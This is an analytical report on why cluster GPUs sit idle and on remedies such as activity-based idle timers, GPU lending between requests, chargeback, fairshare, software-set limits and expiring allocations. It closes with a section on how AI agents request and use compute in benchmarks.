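By default, AMD's cluster software ends a job that has passed its idle time limit only when another job is waiting for GPUs. Administrators can instead choose "Always", which ends the job as soon as it reaches the limit. In a demonstration of "Always" by Katsov and colleagues, a user starts a language model, asks it one question and leaves. The software shuts the model down after about 15 minutes, and the user has to deploy it again.

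Uddin (2026) notes in *Stop wasting GPU allocation in Kubernetes with GPU-pruner* that the timers on many machine-learning platforms track activity in the user's session or the age of the job, not whether the GPU is computing. A session-based timer could leave an idle GPU allocated while its owner clicks around the page, and could stop a training run whose owner has gone home. GPU-pruner, an open-source tool for Kubernetes, scales down workloads whose GPUs are idle. A timer based on GPU activity avoids both errors, though users can defeat it by faking activity.

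A badly chosen threshold can stop useful work. With AMD's example settings of 10% and 15 minutes, a timer could end many of ASI's live generative models, which typically run below that threshold. It would also end a failover replica waiting for an emergency, and a job that spends 20 minutes downloading data before computing. AMD's default policy wouldn't protect them on a busy cluster, because another job would nearly always be waiting. A safer approach is to exempt live services and failover replicas from the timer and check their request logs instead.

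Notebooks cause a different problem, because stopping one deletes the variables its owner has built up. *LooseLeaf* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the notebook service from Modal, a company that rents out GPUs on demand. The service shuts notebooks down after ten idle minutes. After a shutdown, all the earlier steps had to rerun before the user's next one. One GPU step in ten took 46 seconds or more to start, and the slowest took over an hour.

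Suppose a 15-minute idle timer stops a notebook, its owner returns 45 minutes after the last step, and rebuilding the variables takes 30 minutes on the GPU. Stopping the notebook frees the GPU for 30 minutes, but the owner then has to wait 30 minutes while the GPU repeats earlier work. The timer would have helped only if the owner had stayed away longer or the notebook could save its variables.

### A GPU for each notebook step

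LooseLeaf needs no timer because it gives a notebook a GPU only while a step needs one. Wu and colleagues, who built it, collected 5,004 public machine-learning notebooks and found that 37% never used a GPU. In the median notebook among the rest, 20% of the steps needed one, and the typical GPU step ran for about eight seconds.

A new GPU normally has none of the notebook's data, and copying everything would take too long. While the user is still writing the next step, LooseLeaf reads the code to work out which variables and software packages the step needs, and loads them onto a GPU before the user presses "Run". These are usually a small part of the total. In notebooks with 100 or more variables, the median GPU step read 4% of them. Even users who paste in code written by an AI assistant wait a median of 10.7 seconds before running it, which is usually enough time to load what the step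 needs. After the step, LooseLeaf saves the changes, and another notebook can use the GPU.

Wu and colleagues tested this with up to 72 notebook sessions running at once. Giving each session its own GPU held up to 72 GPUs, compared with 56 for Modal's approach and 24 for LooseLeaf, while the steps never used more than 20 at once. Across the tests, LooseLeaf used 43–70% fewer GPU-hours than one GPU per session. Even with 72 sessions, 95.9% of GPU steps started within a second.

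Wu and colleagues replayed 24 notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, instead of testing with real users. They took the pauses from records of Adobe's platform and of students using an AI assistant. Their results show that the mechanism works on ordinary notebooks, but an administrator can't assume the same savings for a different group of users.

LooseLeaf also makes it harder to hoard GPUs by repeatedly editing a step without running it. Editing makes LooseLeaf prepare a GPU, but the time a notebook can keep an idle GPU depends on how much data its earlier steps have produced, which repeated edits don't increase.

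### Lending between requests

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, goes further by lending GPUs in the gaps between a service's requests. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines about 1,000 rarely used language-model services that held about 4,000 Nvidia H20 GPUs. Services with no real traffic held about 3,000 of these GPUs. Ant keeps these services deployed in case it has to return to an older version or run a test, and automatic health checks keep waking them.

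The other services, with 1,100 GPUs, had traffic but often went without requests for a while. ModelLess puts such a service to sleep after a set time without a request. It moves the model from the GPUs to the server's main memory and lends the GPUs to less urgent work, such as batch jobs. When a request arrives, that work has to give up the GPUs and the model moves back onto them. For a large language model on eight GPUs, going to sleep takes about one second and waking takes three to four seconds, compared with more than four minutes to start the same model from scratch.

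How soon ModelLess lends the GPUs determines how often it has to take them back. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests with different waiting times:

| Idle time before lending | Share of GPU time lent | Recalls per GPU per day | Median loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 52.6% | 194 | 29 seconds |
| 1 minute | 47.8% | 99 | 62 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 37.1% | 16 | 4.8 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 26.7% | 2.8 | 29 minutes |

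With a one-minute wait, the 40 GPUs in the first example would yield about 191 GPU-hours of loans over ten hours instead of 400, and the owner would recall each GPU about 41 times instead of once. The formula for lost work gives 41 × 40 × ½, or about 820 GPU-hours, about four times what the borrower received. It overestimates the loss because most loans end before a job that saves hourly would first save.

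A better estimate comes from the length of the loans. A job that saves hourly keeps nothing from a loan shorter than an hour, and such loans make up 41% of the lent time. The table compares this with other ways of using the same GPUs:

| Loan and borrower | GPU-hours lent | GPU-hours lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-hour loan, job saves hourly | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| ModelLess loans, job saves hourly | 191 | At least 78 | At least 41% |
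| ModelLess loans, job saves every ten minutes | 191 | At least 40 | At least 21% |
| ModelLess loans, batch requests start again | 191 | 16 | 8% |
| ModelLess loans, batch requests pause and resume | 191 | 2 | 1% |

The last two rows use loss rates that Shi and colleagues calculated for a language model processing eight long requests at a time. A paused request keeps its progress in main memory and resumes when the GPUs are free again. Batch requests can therefore use these short loans, but most training jobs can't. An operator who wants to lend to training jobs should wait longer before lending. With a 30-minute wait, the 40 GPUs would yield about 107 GPU-hours, with about one recall per GPU.

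Shi and colleagues estimate that Ant could lend 38% of the GPU time used by services with traffic if it uses a one-minute wait and counts only services that would still meet a loose response-time target. They call this an upper bound because they assumed that borrowers always have work and that all of a service's copies are idle at the same time. If waking took four minutes, less than 8% would be lendable. A strict response-time target for the slowest requests cuts the share to about 15% even when waking takes five seconds.

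In a four-hour test on one server with eight GPUs, pausing the borrower's requests produced 22% more output per unit of GPU time than restarting them, and the owner's median response time was about the same either way. In both cases, about 12% of the owner's requests waited more than two seconds for the first word of an answer, and the slowest 1% waited at least ten seconds. When the borrower's requests were restarted, three model programs crashed and 1.2% of the owner's requests failed. Each method ran only once, so the 22% could change in a repeat.

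### Allocated GPUs and useful work

A higher allocation ratio doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. Duan and colleagues note that GFS is designed to raise allocation, not utilization, and that ASI's live services use little of their GPUs' compute capacity even though the cluster is 93% allocated.

Lending can also raise the ratio through work that is lost. In the first example, monitoring would show 400 GPU-hours allocated to the borrower, although the borrower kept the results of only 380. When the borrower repeats the lost 20 hours of work, those hours count as allocated again. Borrowers' jobs that fail to start properly also raise the ratio, though on ASI these probably took a much smaller share of GPU time than of job records.

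It is better to measure the work that borrowers finish. Shi and colleagues measured the borrower's delivered output and the time the GPUs spent computing. In their four-hour test with paused requests, the eight GPUs computed for 51.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the owner's service alone. The operator of a training cluster could count only the GPU-hours between saved states, excluding any work lost in a recall.

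### Why owners hold back

Owners have reason to refuse to lend GPUs that might come back late. How long they would wait to get the GPUs back matters more than whether they need them right now. A training team might accept Runway's wait of 20 to 30 minutes, but a payment service that lends its failover replicas would be down for that long if its main site failed. None of these operators surveyed owners who declined to lend, so the best evidence of what persuades owners is what the operators had to promise.

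Alibaba pays owners a rebate, lets them choose the lending hours, and allows borrowers to delay a return by at most 60 seconds. The rebate matters because a recall costs the owner something while the borrower gets the benefit. In the first example, the owner was $83 worse off. Owners on ASI lend GPUs every night, which suggests that they usually get them back in time.

Runway guarantees that a team can reclaim its quota, and it keeps reserved quota on servers that never move to the other cluster. Ant has a reserved class of service and accepts only as many of these services as it could run at the same time, so each can always wake, even while its GPUs are on loan. Owners also pay nothing for GPUs while their services sleep, which gives them a reason to let the services sleep.

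One bad recall could undo much of this trust. If a team reclaims its quota the night before a launch and finds that its job has been admitted but has no servers, it may run placeholder jobs from then on so that its GPUs never look idle enough to lend. Operators can reduce that risk by recalling a few loans at random each month as a test, including some at the busiest hour, and publishing how long the slowest recall took.

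## Changing who sets requests and what they cost

Lending makes use of idle GPUs, but each team keeps its quota and keeps making the same requests. An operator who thinks the requests are too large can review them centrally, charge for them, let software set them, or take back what goes unused. The evidence is strongest for letting software set requests. Most of these remedies give teams something new to exaggerate.

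### Amazon's central review

Amazon's retail division launched Project Greenland in July 2024 to allocate GPUs centrally. Late that year, the division was short of more than 1,000 eight-GPU servers. Most public information about the project comes from leaked documents that Business Insider obtained and Data Center Dynamics summarised.

According to those documents, a project must be approved for development, be ready to start, and have dates for its expected benefits. Amazon ranks requests by several factors, including how complete a team's data are and the financial benefit per GPU. Under its guidelines, it does not allocate GPUs first come, first served. The platform tracks GPU use by project and shares idle servers between teams. Amazon can recall GPUs even from an approved project if another looks more valuable. Since 2025, every request has had to go through Greenland.

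Amazon's job notice for a *Senior Technical Program Manager, GenAI/ML GPU Orchestration Service, Alloy Greenland* mentions "15-30% idle capacity across GPU allocation". It attributes this to giving each team its own GPUs, which sit idle when demand is low or work finishes early. The notice doesn't define "idle" or give a period, and a recruiting team has reason to make the opportunity look large.

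Sharing idle GPUs might not have ended the shortage. The division lacked more than 8,000 GPUs. To have that many idle GPUs to redistribute, it would have needed a fleet of about 27,000 if 30% were idle, or about 53,000 if 15% were. Neither account gives the size of the fleet.

Data Center Dynamics credits Greenland with ending the shortage, but the Amazon spokesperson it quotes credits the extra capacity AWS supplied. Neither gives the share of GPUs left idle after Greenland's launch, so the effect of central review is unknown.

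Ranking projects by forecast benefit per GPU gives teams a reason to request fewer GPUs, but also to exaggerate their forecasts. Suppose one team asks for 40 GPUs and forecasts a benefit of $6 million, or $150,000 per GPU, while another asks for ten and forecasts $2 million, or $200,000 per GPU. The first team can overtake the second by cutting its request to 25 GPUs, which is what Amazon wants, or by raising its forecast to $9 million without giving up any GPUs. Amazon could discourage inflated forecasts by comparing them with results a year later. Research projects with uncertain benefits would still rank low.

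A slow review also gives teams a reason to hold on to GPUs. In the earlier hold-or-release example, a team with eight GPUs lost $4,000 for each day of delay. If getting GPUs back took a ten-day review, holding them would cost less than releasing them for gaps of up to 69 days. The threat of a recall discourages holding, but only if Amazon finds the idle GPUs first.

Smaller organisations can pool GPUs without ranking projects. In *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a group at RMIT University in Melbourne that joined its separate GPU workstations into one cluster. They count a machine as idle when it stays below 5% utilization for 30 minutes, and estimate that separately held machines typically average under 30% utilization. They report no utilization figure for the pooled cluster.

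### What a bill charges for

Chargeback means billing a team for the capacity it holds, and showback means only showing it the bill. Either can discourage idle holdings only if the bill goes up when a team holds more. Suppose a team has a quota of 64 GPUs and its jobs hold 40, of which 20 do nothing. The other 20 run at half their capacity, so the team uses the equivalent of ten. At $3 per GPU-hour, its bill for a 730-hour month depends on what the operator counts:

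| What the operator counts | Monthly bill | Saving from releasing the 20 idle GPUs | Saving from giving up 24 GPUs of unused quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | $21,900 | None | None |
| GPUs held by jobs | $87,600 | $43,800 | None |
| Quota | $140,160 | None | $52,560 |

Charging only for compute used makes idle GPUs free to hold. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2025), in *Agora*, propose this pricing for cloud providers, with the GPU's performance counters metering use, to attract customers for whom a flat hourly rate is too expensive. In their model, the change usually reduces revenue if the provider gains no new customers. It helps in 86% of cases where the provider serves 15–30% of its potential market, but in only 10% where it serves over 60%. An operator who wants teams to release GPUs in an already full cluster should charge teams for the GPUs they hold.

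Bills also have to reach the right team. *Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (2026) simulated a month's bill of $38,400 for a Kubernetes cluster with two teams. Each team's service ran in groups of pods, each with one leader and either one or three workers. When only the leaders had team labels, 65.9% of the cost, about $25,300, was not assigned to either team. Labelling the workers too raised the correctly assigned share to 95.6%, leaving only the cost of the cluster's idle capacity unassigned.

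The same simulation shows how a plausible billing rule can charge the wrong team. GPUs that share a model spend time exchanging data, which accounted for $12,059 of the month's total cost. If the operator splits that amount by the number of tokens each team processed, one team is charged $3,737 for the other's communication. The error falls to $166 when communication takes up only 10% of GPU time.

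### Whether teams respond to the bill

The best evidence comes from Google, which charges its internal users for the processors and memory they reserve, whether or not they use them, and also limits how much they can reserve with quotas. In *Autopilot*, Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) write that charging and quotas both help but have "only limited effect". Jobs whose owners set their own memory limits left an average of 46% to 60% of the limit unused.

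Rzadca and colleagues explain that requesting too little usually hurts a team far more than a smaller bill helps it. They also estimate that changing one job's limits by hand takes about 30 minutes, including review and monitoring. Owners of 10,000 jobs made such changes only 334 times in a month.

Bills may work better for GPUs than for memory, because one idle GPU at $3 an hour costs $2,190 a month, enough to justify half an hour of an engineer's time. Google's account includes no test of this and no figures from before Google introduced charging. Alibaba's departments pay for the GPUs they request but still leave many idle.

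A bill also does little to discourage idle reservations if the team can't spend the savings on anything else. In the earlier example of a $400,000 annual budget, the team gives up nothing by paying for idle GPUs, and if finance bases the next budget on this year's spending, the team has a reason to spend every dollar.

US government agencies, which often lose unspent money at the end of the year, behave this way. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that federal procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and that IT projects bought at year-end had substantially lower quality ratings. An earlier version of the paper (2013) reports that the one agency allowed to carry over unspent IT money showed neither the spike nor the drop in quality. One agency is weak evidence, but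 the result supports letting teams keep part of what they save.

### Fairshare and how quickly it forgets

Fairshare charges teams in priority instead of money. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, gives the formula in SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm*:

F = 2^(−U ÷ S ÷ d).

S is the share of the cluster that the team is entitled to, U is its share of recent usage, and d is a setting that softens the effect and is normally 1. With d = 1, F is 1 for a team that has used nothing, falls to 0.5 when the team has used exactly its share, and moves towards zero with heavier use.

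"Recent" depends on a half-life, the time after which past usage counts half as much. Suppose two teams, A and B, are each entitled to half of a cluster that nobody else uses. A used 10,000 GPU-hours two weeks ago and nothing since, and B has just used 5,000. With a seven-day half-life, A's usage has halved twice, to 2,500. A now accounts for a third of recent usage and B for two-thirds, so A gets F = 2^(−0.67) = 0.63 and B gets 2^(−1.33) = 0.40. A's next job goes first, although A has used twice as much as B in total.

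| Half-life | A's usage still counted | A's priority factor | B's priority factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Less than 1 GPU-hour | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 7 days | 2,500 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 14 days | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No decay | 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives seven days as the default half-life. Administrators set the weight of F relative to the other factors in a job's priority. In SchedMD's example settings, F is worth up to 10,000 points and waiting time up to 1,000, so B's job could not overtake A's by waiting. Since release 19.05, Slurm has used a different method, Fair Tree, by default, but the half-life setting still applies. In SchedMD's support ticket *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025), an engineer calculates that a one-day half-life erases 96.9% of an idle user's past usage in five days.

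Slurm counts the capacity that jobs hold, so an idle job lowers its owner's priority as much as a busy one. By default, however, it counts only processor time, so GPUs don't affect priority unless administrators give them a weight. Without that weight, a notebook that holds eight GPUs and eight processors counts the same as a job that holds only eight processors. If each GPU counts as 16 processors, the notebook counts 17 times as much.

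Even with the right weights, fairshare does little to deter teams from holding GPUs. It only changes the order of waiting jobs, so a team that already has its GPUs loses nothing until it submits another job. It can even encourage holding, because a heavy user who releases GPUs goes to the back of the queue and can avoid that by keeping an old job alive. Time limits on jobs prevent this by making everyone eventually queue again.

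NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* describes time-based fairshare for Kubernetes, which applies only to capacity beyond teams' guaranteed quotas. The scheduler compares each team's use of this capacity over a window, one week by default, with the share it should have had, then raises or lowers the team's weight. The K-value setting controls the size of this adjustment.

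In NVIDIA's example, a language-model team has 30 guaranteed GPUs on a 100-GPU cluster and a vision team has 20, which leaves 50 to share. The language-model team needs 40 of the shared GPUs for a training run, but with equal weights its fair share is 25. The vision team always has smaller jobs ready, so the large job waits indefinitely. A scheduler that accounts for past use raises the language-model team's weight until the job can run. NVIDIA demonstrated this with a simulator.

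This method stops one team from monopolising the shared pool, but it doesn't discourage hoarding within guaranteed quotas. If the vision team filled its 20 guaranteed GPUs with idle notebooks, its claim on the other 50 wouldn't shrink. It is unclear from NVIDIA's post whether "consumed" means GPUs that jobs held or GPUs that were busy. If it means busy GPUs, holding idle GPUs in the shared pool wouldn't reduce a team's claim either.

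The scheduler that Wang and colleagues designed deliberately avoids penalising idle quota. It ranks teams by

allocated GPUs ÷ the smaller of quota and current demand,

and serves the team with the lowest score first. If a team has a quota of 20 and holds ten GPUs, it scores 0.5 whether it asks for 60 or 200, so asking for more than its quota gains it nothing. But a team that needs only the ten it has can lower its score from 1 to 0.5 by submitting another ten GPUs' worth of placeholder jobs.

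### Letting software set the request

Google's answer to the limited effect of charging was Autopilot, which sets jobs' processor and memory limits from their past use. The memory version works as follows:

1. Monitoring software records each task's peak memory use in every five-minute window.
2. Autopilot weights recent readings more heavily, so that a reading from two days ago counts half as much as a new one.
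3. It picks a high point in the weighted readings. For jobs that can't tolerate a crash, this is the recent peak, and for more tolerant ones it is lower.
4. It adds a safety margin of 10–15% and uses the highest recommendation from the past hour.

A crash-sensitive job with a recent peak of 40 GB would get a limit of up to 46 GB, even if its owner would have asked for 100 GB. A more elaborate version runs many such models with different settings and chooses the one that would have done best on the job's past use, penalizing limits that are too low, too high, or changed too often.

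Rzadca and colleagues measured slack, the part of a job's limit that it doesn't use:

| Who set the memory limit | Average slack |
|---|---|
| Owner, with tasks killed as soon as they exceed it | 60% |
| Owner, with tasks killed only when the machine runs short | 46% |
| Autopilot, simpler method | 31% |
| Autopilot, many models | 23% |

These jobs weren't randomly assigned to Autopilot, so some of the difference may come from which jobs used it. A better test compared 500 jobs before and after they switched. Their average slack fell from 75% to 20%, the memory they wasted fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162, and the number of days on which a job ran out of memory at least once fell from 348 to 48. This test excludes jobs that failed to switch, though Rzadca and colleagues report that few did.

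To get teams to accept this, Google showed owners what limits Autopilot would have set for their jobs, then made it the default for all new jobs and for existing small ones. It gave notice and let owners opt out. Rzadca and colleagues report almost no complaints. By 2020, jobs on Autopilot accounted for over 48% of Google's resource use. Some teams preferred to supply their own sizing rules, and within three months of Google allowing this, those rules covered 13% of the fleet's resources.

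With tighter limits, bugs that a generous limit had hidden began to crash jobs, and one team blamed Autopilot for weeks before it found a fault in its own program. Owners can also still keep a high limit by having a program fill memory it doesn't need, though Rzadca and colleagues don't report anyone doing this.

### Why GPUs are harder to rightsize

Rightsizing, or cutting a request to match the workload's observed use, is easier for memory than for GPUs. Autopilot can take 5 GB from a task that has too much memory, but clusters usually allocate GPUs whole. A job that uses the equivalent of 1.2 GPUs still needs two, so 40% of their capacity goes unused however accurately the software predicts the job's needs.

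Borg can change a task's memory limit while it runs, and services with many copies can survive the loss of one. But a training job typically fixes its number of GPUs at the start and stops if it loses one, so a wrong guess wastes work on all of them. Past use is also a poorer guide for training jobs, because they are often new or different each time. Autopilot works best for services that run for weeks, and jobs less than a day old had much more slack.

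The readings can mislead the software. A live generative model can fill a GPU's memory while barely using its compute capacity, as on Alibaba's ASI cluster. Software that relied on compute readings might cut the request even though the service needs all that memory, whereas memory readings would lead it to leave the request alone.

The number of copies of a service is easier to adjust than the size of each one. Autopilot sets the number by dividing the service's recent peak load by a target utilization that the owner chooses. If the load peaked at the equivalent of 12 fully busy GPUs and the target is 60%, the service gets 20 copies. Most owners at Google set it to wait days after demand falls before removing copies, with about 40% choosing two days and 35% choosing three. A GPU service with those settings would keep its daytime size every night, so it would still need something like Alibaba's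 nightly lending.

### Allocations that expire

Supercomputing centres award projects a fixed amount of computing time for a year and take some back if a project falls behind. In *Allocation Reductions*, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which serves researchers funded by the US Department of Energy, says it does this to move time from slow projects to those running out and to prevent a rush to use the machine at the end of the year. On 1 April 2024, only 27.0% of its projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their GPU award by the end of the year, while 7.3% had already used that much. By 1 October, 39.7% were on pace and 23.9% had already used at least 90%.

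In 2024, NERSC took back half of the time a project had planned to use but hadn't. In an example from its *Allocation Reductions*, a project with 1,000 node-hours planned to use 250 in the first quarter but used only 50, so it lost 100. Other centres cut unused balances by fixed percentages. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, projects in one of its programmes that have used less than 10% of their time by 1 November 2026 will lose a quarter of the remainder, and those that have used between 10% and 25% will lose 15%. EMSL's *Lack of Use* limits reductions so that a project never has less time left than if it had used its time at a steady rate.

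These rules differ greatly in whether they reward pointless work. Suppose a project with a million node-hours planned to use 250,000 by its first review but has used only 90,000. It could run 20,000 node-hours of filler jobs just before the review.

| Rule | Balance left without filler | Balance left with filler | Effect of the filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE, fixed thresholds | 682,500 | 756,500 | Gains 74,000 |
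| NERSC 2024, half the shortfall | 830,000 | 820,000 | Loses 10,000 |
| EMSL, cut to the floor | 750,000 | 750,000 | None |

The fixed threshold rewards running filler jobs because crossing it changes the percentage cut from the whole balance. The DOE programme also emails projects their usage two weeks before the cut, which gives honest projects time to catch up and others time to run filler jobs. Projects can ask for an exemption in writing.

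NERSC itself used fixed thresholds in the past. In 2005, it removed half of the unused balance from projects that had used less than 10% of their allocation and a quarter from those that had used less than 25%, according to its announcement to users, *redistribution of underutilzed allocations June 7* (Verdier, 2005). The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) still has thresholds, but under its *Pullback Policy* they set only the maximum cut, and staff decide each case after talking to the project's leaders. This makes filler less reliable as a way to avoid cuts, but it takes more staff time.

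If cuts are based on a project's own plan, the project can avoid them by planning to do most of its work late in the year. NERSC checks for this across all projects and works with users if too many have planned for the same quarter.

People whose requests are cut can also learn to ask for more. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015), an interview study, quotes a scientist whose project requested 62 million hours and received 50 million: "We should have asked for 75 million hours". Another project requested 15 million hours and received 12 million, but it used its time heavily and eventually got the full 15 million, which is how the quarterly adjustments were meant to work.

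Judging need by past use may also penalize groups for becoming more efficient. A physics group had an award of 200,000 node-hours at NERSC for 2025 but had used only 86,000 by late December, largely because it had made its software more efficient. For 2026 it received 50,000, far less than it had asked for. In an email to colleagues titled *NERSC AY 2026 DOE Mission Science Allocation Award*, Austregesilo (2025) assumes that the low usage was part of the reason. He adds that the award should nearly cover the group's needs and that it can apply for more, so the cut may have been accurate. Even so, groups have less reason to improve their code if they expect a smaller award as a result.

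A company could apply the NERSC rule to GPU quotas by reviewing them each quarter and cutting each team's quota by half the amount its use fell short of its own forecast. A team with a quota of 64 GPUs that forecast an average of 60 and used 20 would lose 20. The operator should exempt failover capacity, which is supposed to go unused, and quickly return GPUs to any team that later needs them. Otherwise, teams will respond as the scientist with 62 million hours did.

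### Matching remedies to causes

No single remedy covers all the causes of idle capacity, and several can appear to succeed because teams have changed what the monitor records. The last column lists a measure that would reveal such a change or show that the remedy isn't working.

| Cause of idleness | Remedy to try first | Measure that would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
| Inefficient code in running jobs | Help with data loading and batch sizes | Utilization rises but training steps or answers per GPU-hour don't |
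| Notebooks left open | Idle timer based on GPU activity, or a GPU for each step | Short, regular bursts of activity with no file or network traffic |
| Fragmentation | Moving jobs and matching processors to GPUs | Jobs with quota still wait while enough GPUs are free |
| Jobs that never start | Automatic release and repair of faulty machines | GPU-hours held by such jobs stay the same |
| Quota unused between bursts of work | Lending with guaranteed recall | The slowest recall takes longer than promised |
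| Quota larger than the team needs | Quarterly cuts in proportion to the shortfall | Use jumps just before each review, or new requests grow |
| Padded processor and memory requests | Limits set by software | More crashes, or more owners opting out |
| GPUs kept for fear of the queue | Shorter worst-case waits, then a charge for GPUs held | Idle holdings last as long as before the charge |
| Too many failover replicas | Sizing by formula and a failover test | The test uses far fewer replicas than the team holds |
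| Servers and reservations nobody cancelled | Showback with a named owner for each | The share of the bill without an owner stays high |
| GPUs tied up in low-value projects | Central review by expected return | Benefits a year later fall well short of forecasts |

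## What the record suggests about AI agents that request compute

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Some agents now start training jobs or rent cloud servers. Nearly all the evidence above about hoarding, gaming and remedies comes from people and firms, so applying it to agents relies on analogy. An agent may join the same queue as an engineer but lose much less by waiting, so each assumed similarity needs to be tested separately.

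How AI agents request compute will matter more as people run more of them. *R³-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage at least three agents at once in a given week.

### Whether the conditions for hoarding hold

Teams hold GPUs partly because getting them back is slow, and it is just as slow for an agent. In the hold-or-release calculation, most of the loss from waiting was engineers' time. But when an agent waits two days, almost nothing is lost unless a person needs its answer.

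A time limit on an agent's run can give it good reason to keep its GPU between experiments. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, each run lasts up to ten hours. Those agents have a GPU from the start. But if an agent with the same limit had to queue for two hours, about the median wait for a single-GPU job at Princeton, it would lose a fifth of its run.

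Getting cloud servers back can be even harder. Andy Jassy said in October 2026 that AWS had sold out its capacity for 2026 and most of 2027, apart from an amount it always leaves for on-demand customers, according to The Hans India's *AWS capacity sold out for 2026, much of 2027 already booked*.

An agent never pays for the GPUs it holds, and its user may not be tracking what they cost. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) describes a run in which the agent's tokens cost about $2 and the GPUs it held cost about $520. A user who tracked only token spending would have seen less than half a percent of the total.

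Ownership is probably less clear when an agent requests compute than when a person does. When a team forgets to cancel a reservation, at least a person once asked for it. An agent's server may run under an engineer's account or a service account that several teams share. If the engineer doesn't know that the agent started it, nobody will think to stop it.

Proportional rationing is the condition that applies least to AI agents, because people negotiate quotas and agents mostly work within them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tests whether agents competing for shares of a fixed resource coordinate or play selfishly. It uses the Kelly mechanism, in which players pay for their bids. GPU requests are often free, so results from that game wouldn't settle whether agents pad their requests.

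A more immediate risk is that one person can get a larger share by running several agents that the scheduler counts as separate users. Suppose ten people share 100 GPUs equally and each could use far more than ten. If one of them replaces her account with five agents, each with its own account, the scheduler divides the GPUs among 14 users instead of ten. Each account gets about seven, so she gets about 36 in total, even though none of her agents has misstated its needs. The scheduler can prevent this by counting all of a person's agents as one user.

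### What agents make easier and harder

An agent can release a GPU and request it again with almost no effort. It could also change a job's limits in seconds, a task that took job owners at Google about 30 minutes. If the queue is short, the agent could hold a GPU only while it has something to run, as LooseLeaf does for notebooks.

An operator can also require an agent to log a reason for every request, which people would find tedious to do themselves. The model generates this reason, which may not describe what led to the request. The useful parts are the ones the operator can check, such as the next job's name and planned start time.

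Operators can also run an agent on the same task many times and change only the queue wait, which a manager can't do with an engineer.

Agents can also increase their demand very quickly. In an interview that Stevens summarises, an executive at ScaleOps described a customer whose agent workload went from zero to 42 processors in under a minute and then fell idle again. If such a burst lasted five minutes in every hour, a permanent reservation of 42 processors would be idle 92% of the time. The executive also said that agent workloads are 80% more likely than ordinary services to fail for lack of resources, and that a failed agent may start over. If that is right, people who deploy agents have a strong reason to pad their requests. The article gives no data for the 80% figure, and ScaleOps has a commercial interest in the claim.

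An agent's session can also end before the agent cleans up. Suppose an agent rents eight GPUs, starts a training run and uses up its token budget before the run finishes. No agent is then left to shut the servers down, whereas an engineer whose laptop crashes will still remember them the next morning.

Finally, agents may copy people's habit of requesting more than they need. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including job scripts with 24-hour time limits and templates with padded memory requests. It's a guess that agents do the same, but an operator could check by comparing the time agents request with the time their jobs take, as Sheinberg and colleagues did for people's jobs at Princeton.

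### How agents used the GPUs they were given

The most direct measurements come from ComputeWise, which Salesforce researchers built to test how well agents use GPUs. In most of its nine research tasks, the agent holds four GPUs until it gives its answer. The GPUs are simulated by replaying recorded training runs at their original speed, so an eight-hour job still takes eight hours and returns the real run's results.

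Across eight models, agents spent 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work. The GPUs sat idle for the other 26%. A quarter of the runs took at least twice as long as they would have with a careful schedule.

Some of the idle time probably came from the order in which agents started jobs. In one task, the agent has to run 40 evaluations, one of which takes 8.1 hours. The instructions list that evaluation 36th, and no file gives its runtime. An agent that follows the list starts it near the end, and the other three GPUs run out of work before it finishes.

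Unneeded work is harder to spot than idle GPUs. Pakhomov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, which of nine optimizers (methods for adjusting a model during training) it should adopt under a stated rule. Eight of the nine failed the rule within half an hour of training, but the agent trained all of them to the end, for a total of 50 runs. It got the right answer after 19 hours, while a careful schedule needed four. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time, so an idle timer would not have caught the unneeded runs.

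Simple instructions helped agents schedule simple work. Given a list of 14 short jobs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 divided them among the GPUs in advance and took 1.45 times as long as the best schedule. Adding one sentence that asked it not to leave a GPU idle while work remained cut that to 1.02 times. On the nine research tasks, neither that sentence nor a job scheduler solved the problem, and the share of GPU time spent on unneeded work rose from 21% to about 25%. A program that ran the jobs for the agent removed over 80% of the extra time across five models. It made the agent list in advance which jobs it needed and which early results would make others unnecessary, then started and stopped the jobs itself.

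These figures don't measure how much GPU time agents waste in ordinary research. Pakhomov and colleagues started with 28 realistic designs and dropped 12 because agents wasted too little time on them. They also dropped two because the added sentence fixed the waste, so the finding that a sentence isn't enough partly results from how they chose the tasks.

The figures don't show that agents waste more compute than people, because Pakhomov and colleagues compare agents with a careful schedule, not with engineers doing the same tasks. They note that on Microsoft's Philly cluster, where people submitted the jobs, successful jobs spent an average of 62% of their GPU time after coming within 0.1% of their lowest training loss. They also cite Athanor, a 104-hour project in which an agent's jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available time, and a GPU sat idle waiting for the agent less than 1% of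 the time.

*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Oracle that gave agents 12 hours of GPU time to adapt a language model to a customer's database. The planning agent scheduled ten hours of experiments, but the agent that carried out the plan used less than five and left the rest idle, though it could have used the time to compare starting models and training methods. In other runs, the software also applied the 12-hour training limit to the final tests, so the agent skipped one. This is one project with a handful of runs, but it shows how a reservation can sit idle without anyone trying to keep it.

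### Agents sharing a limited resource

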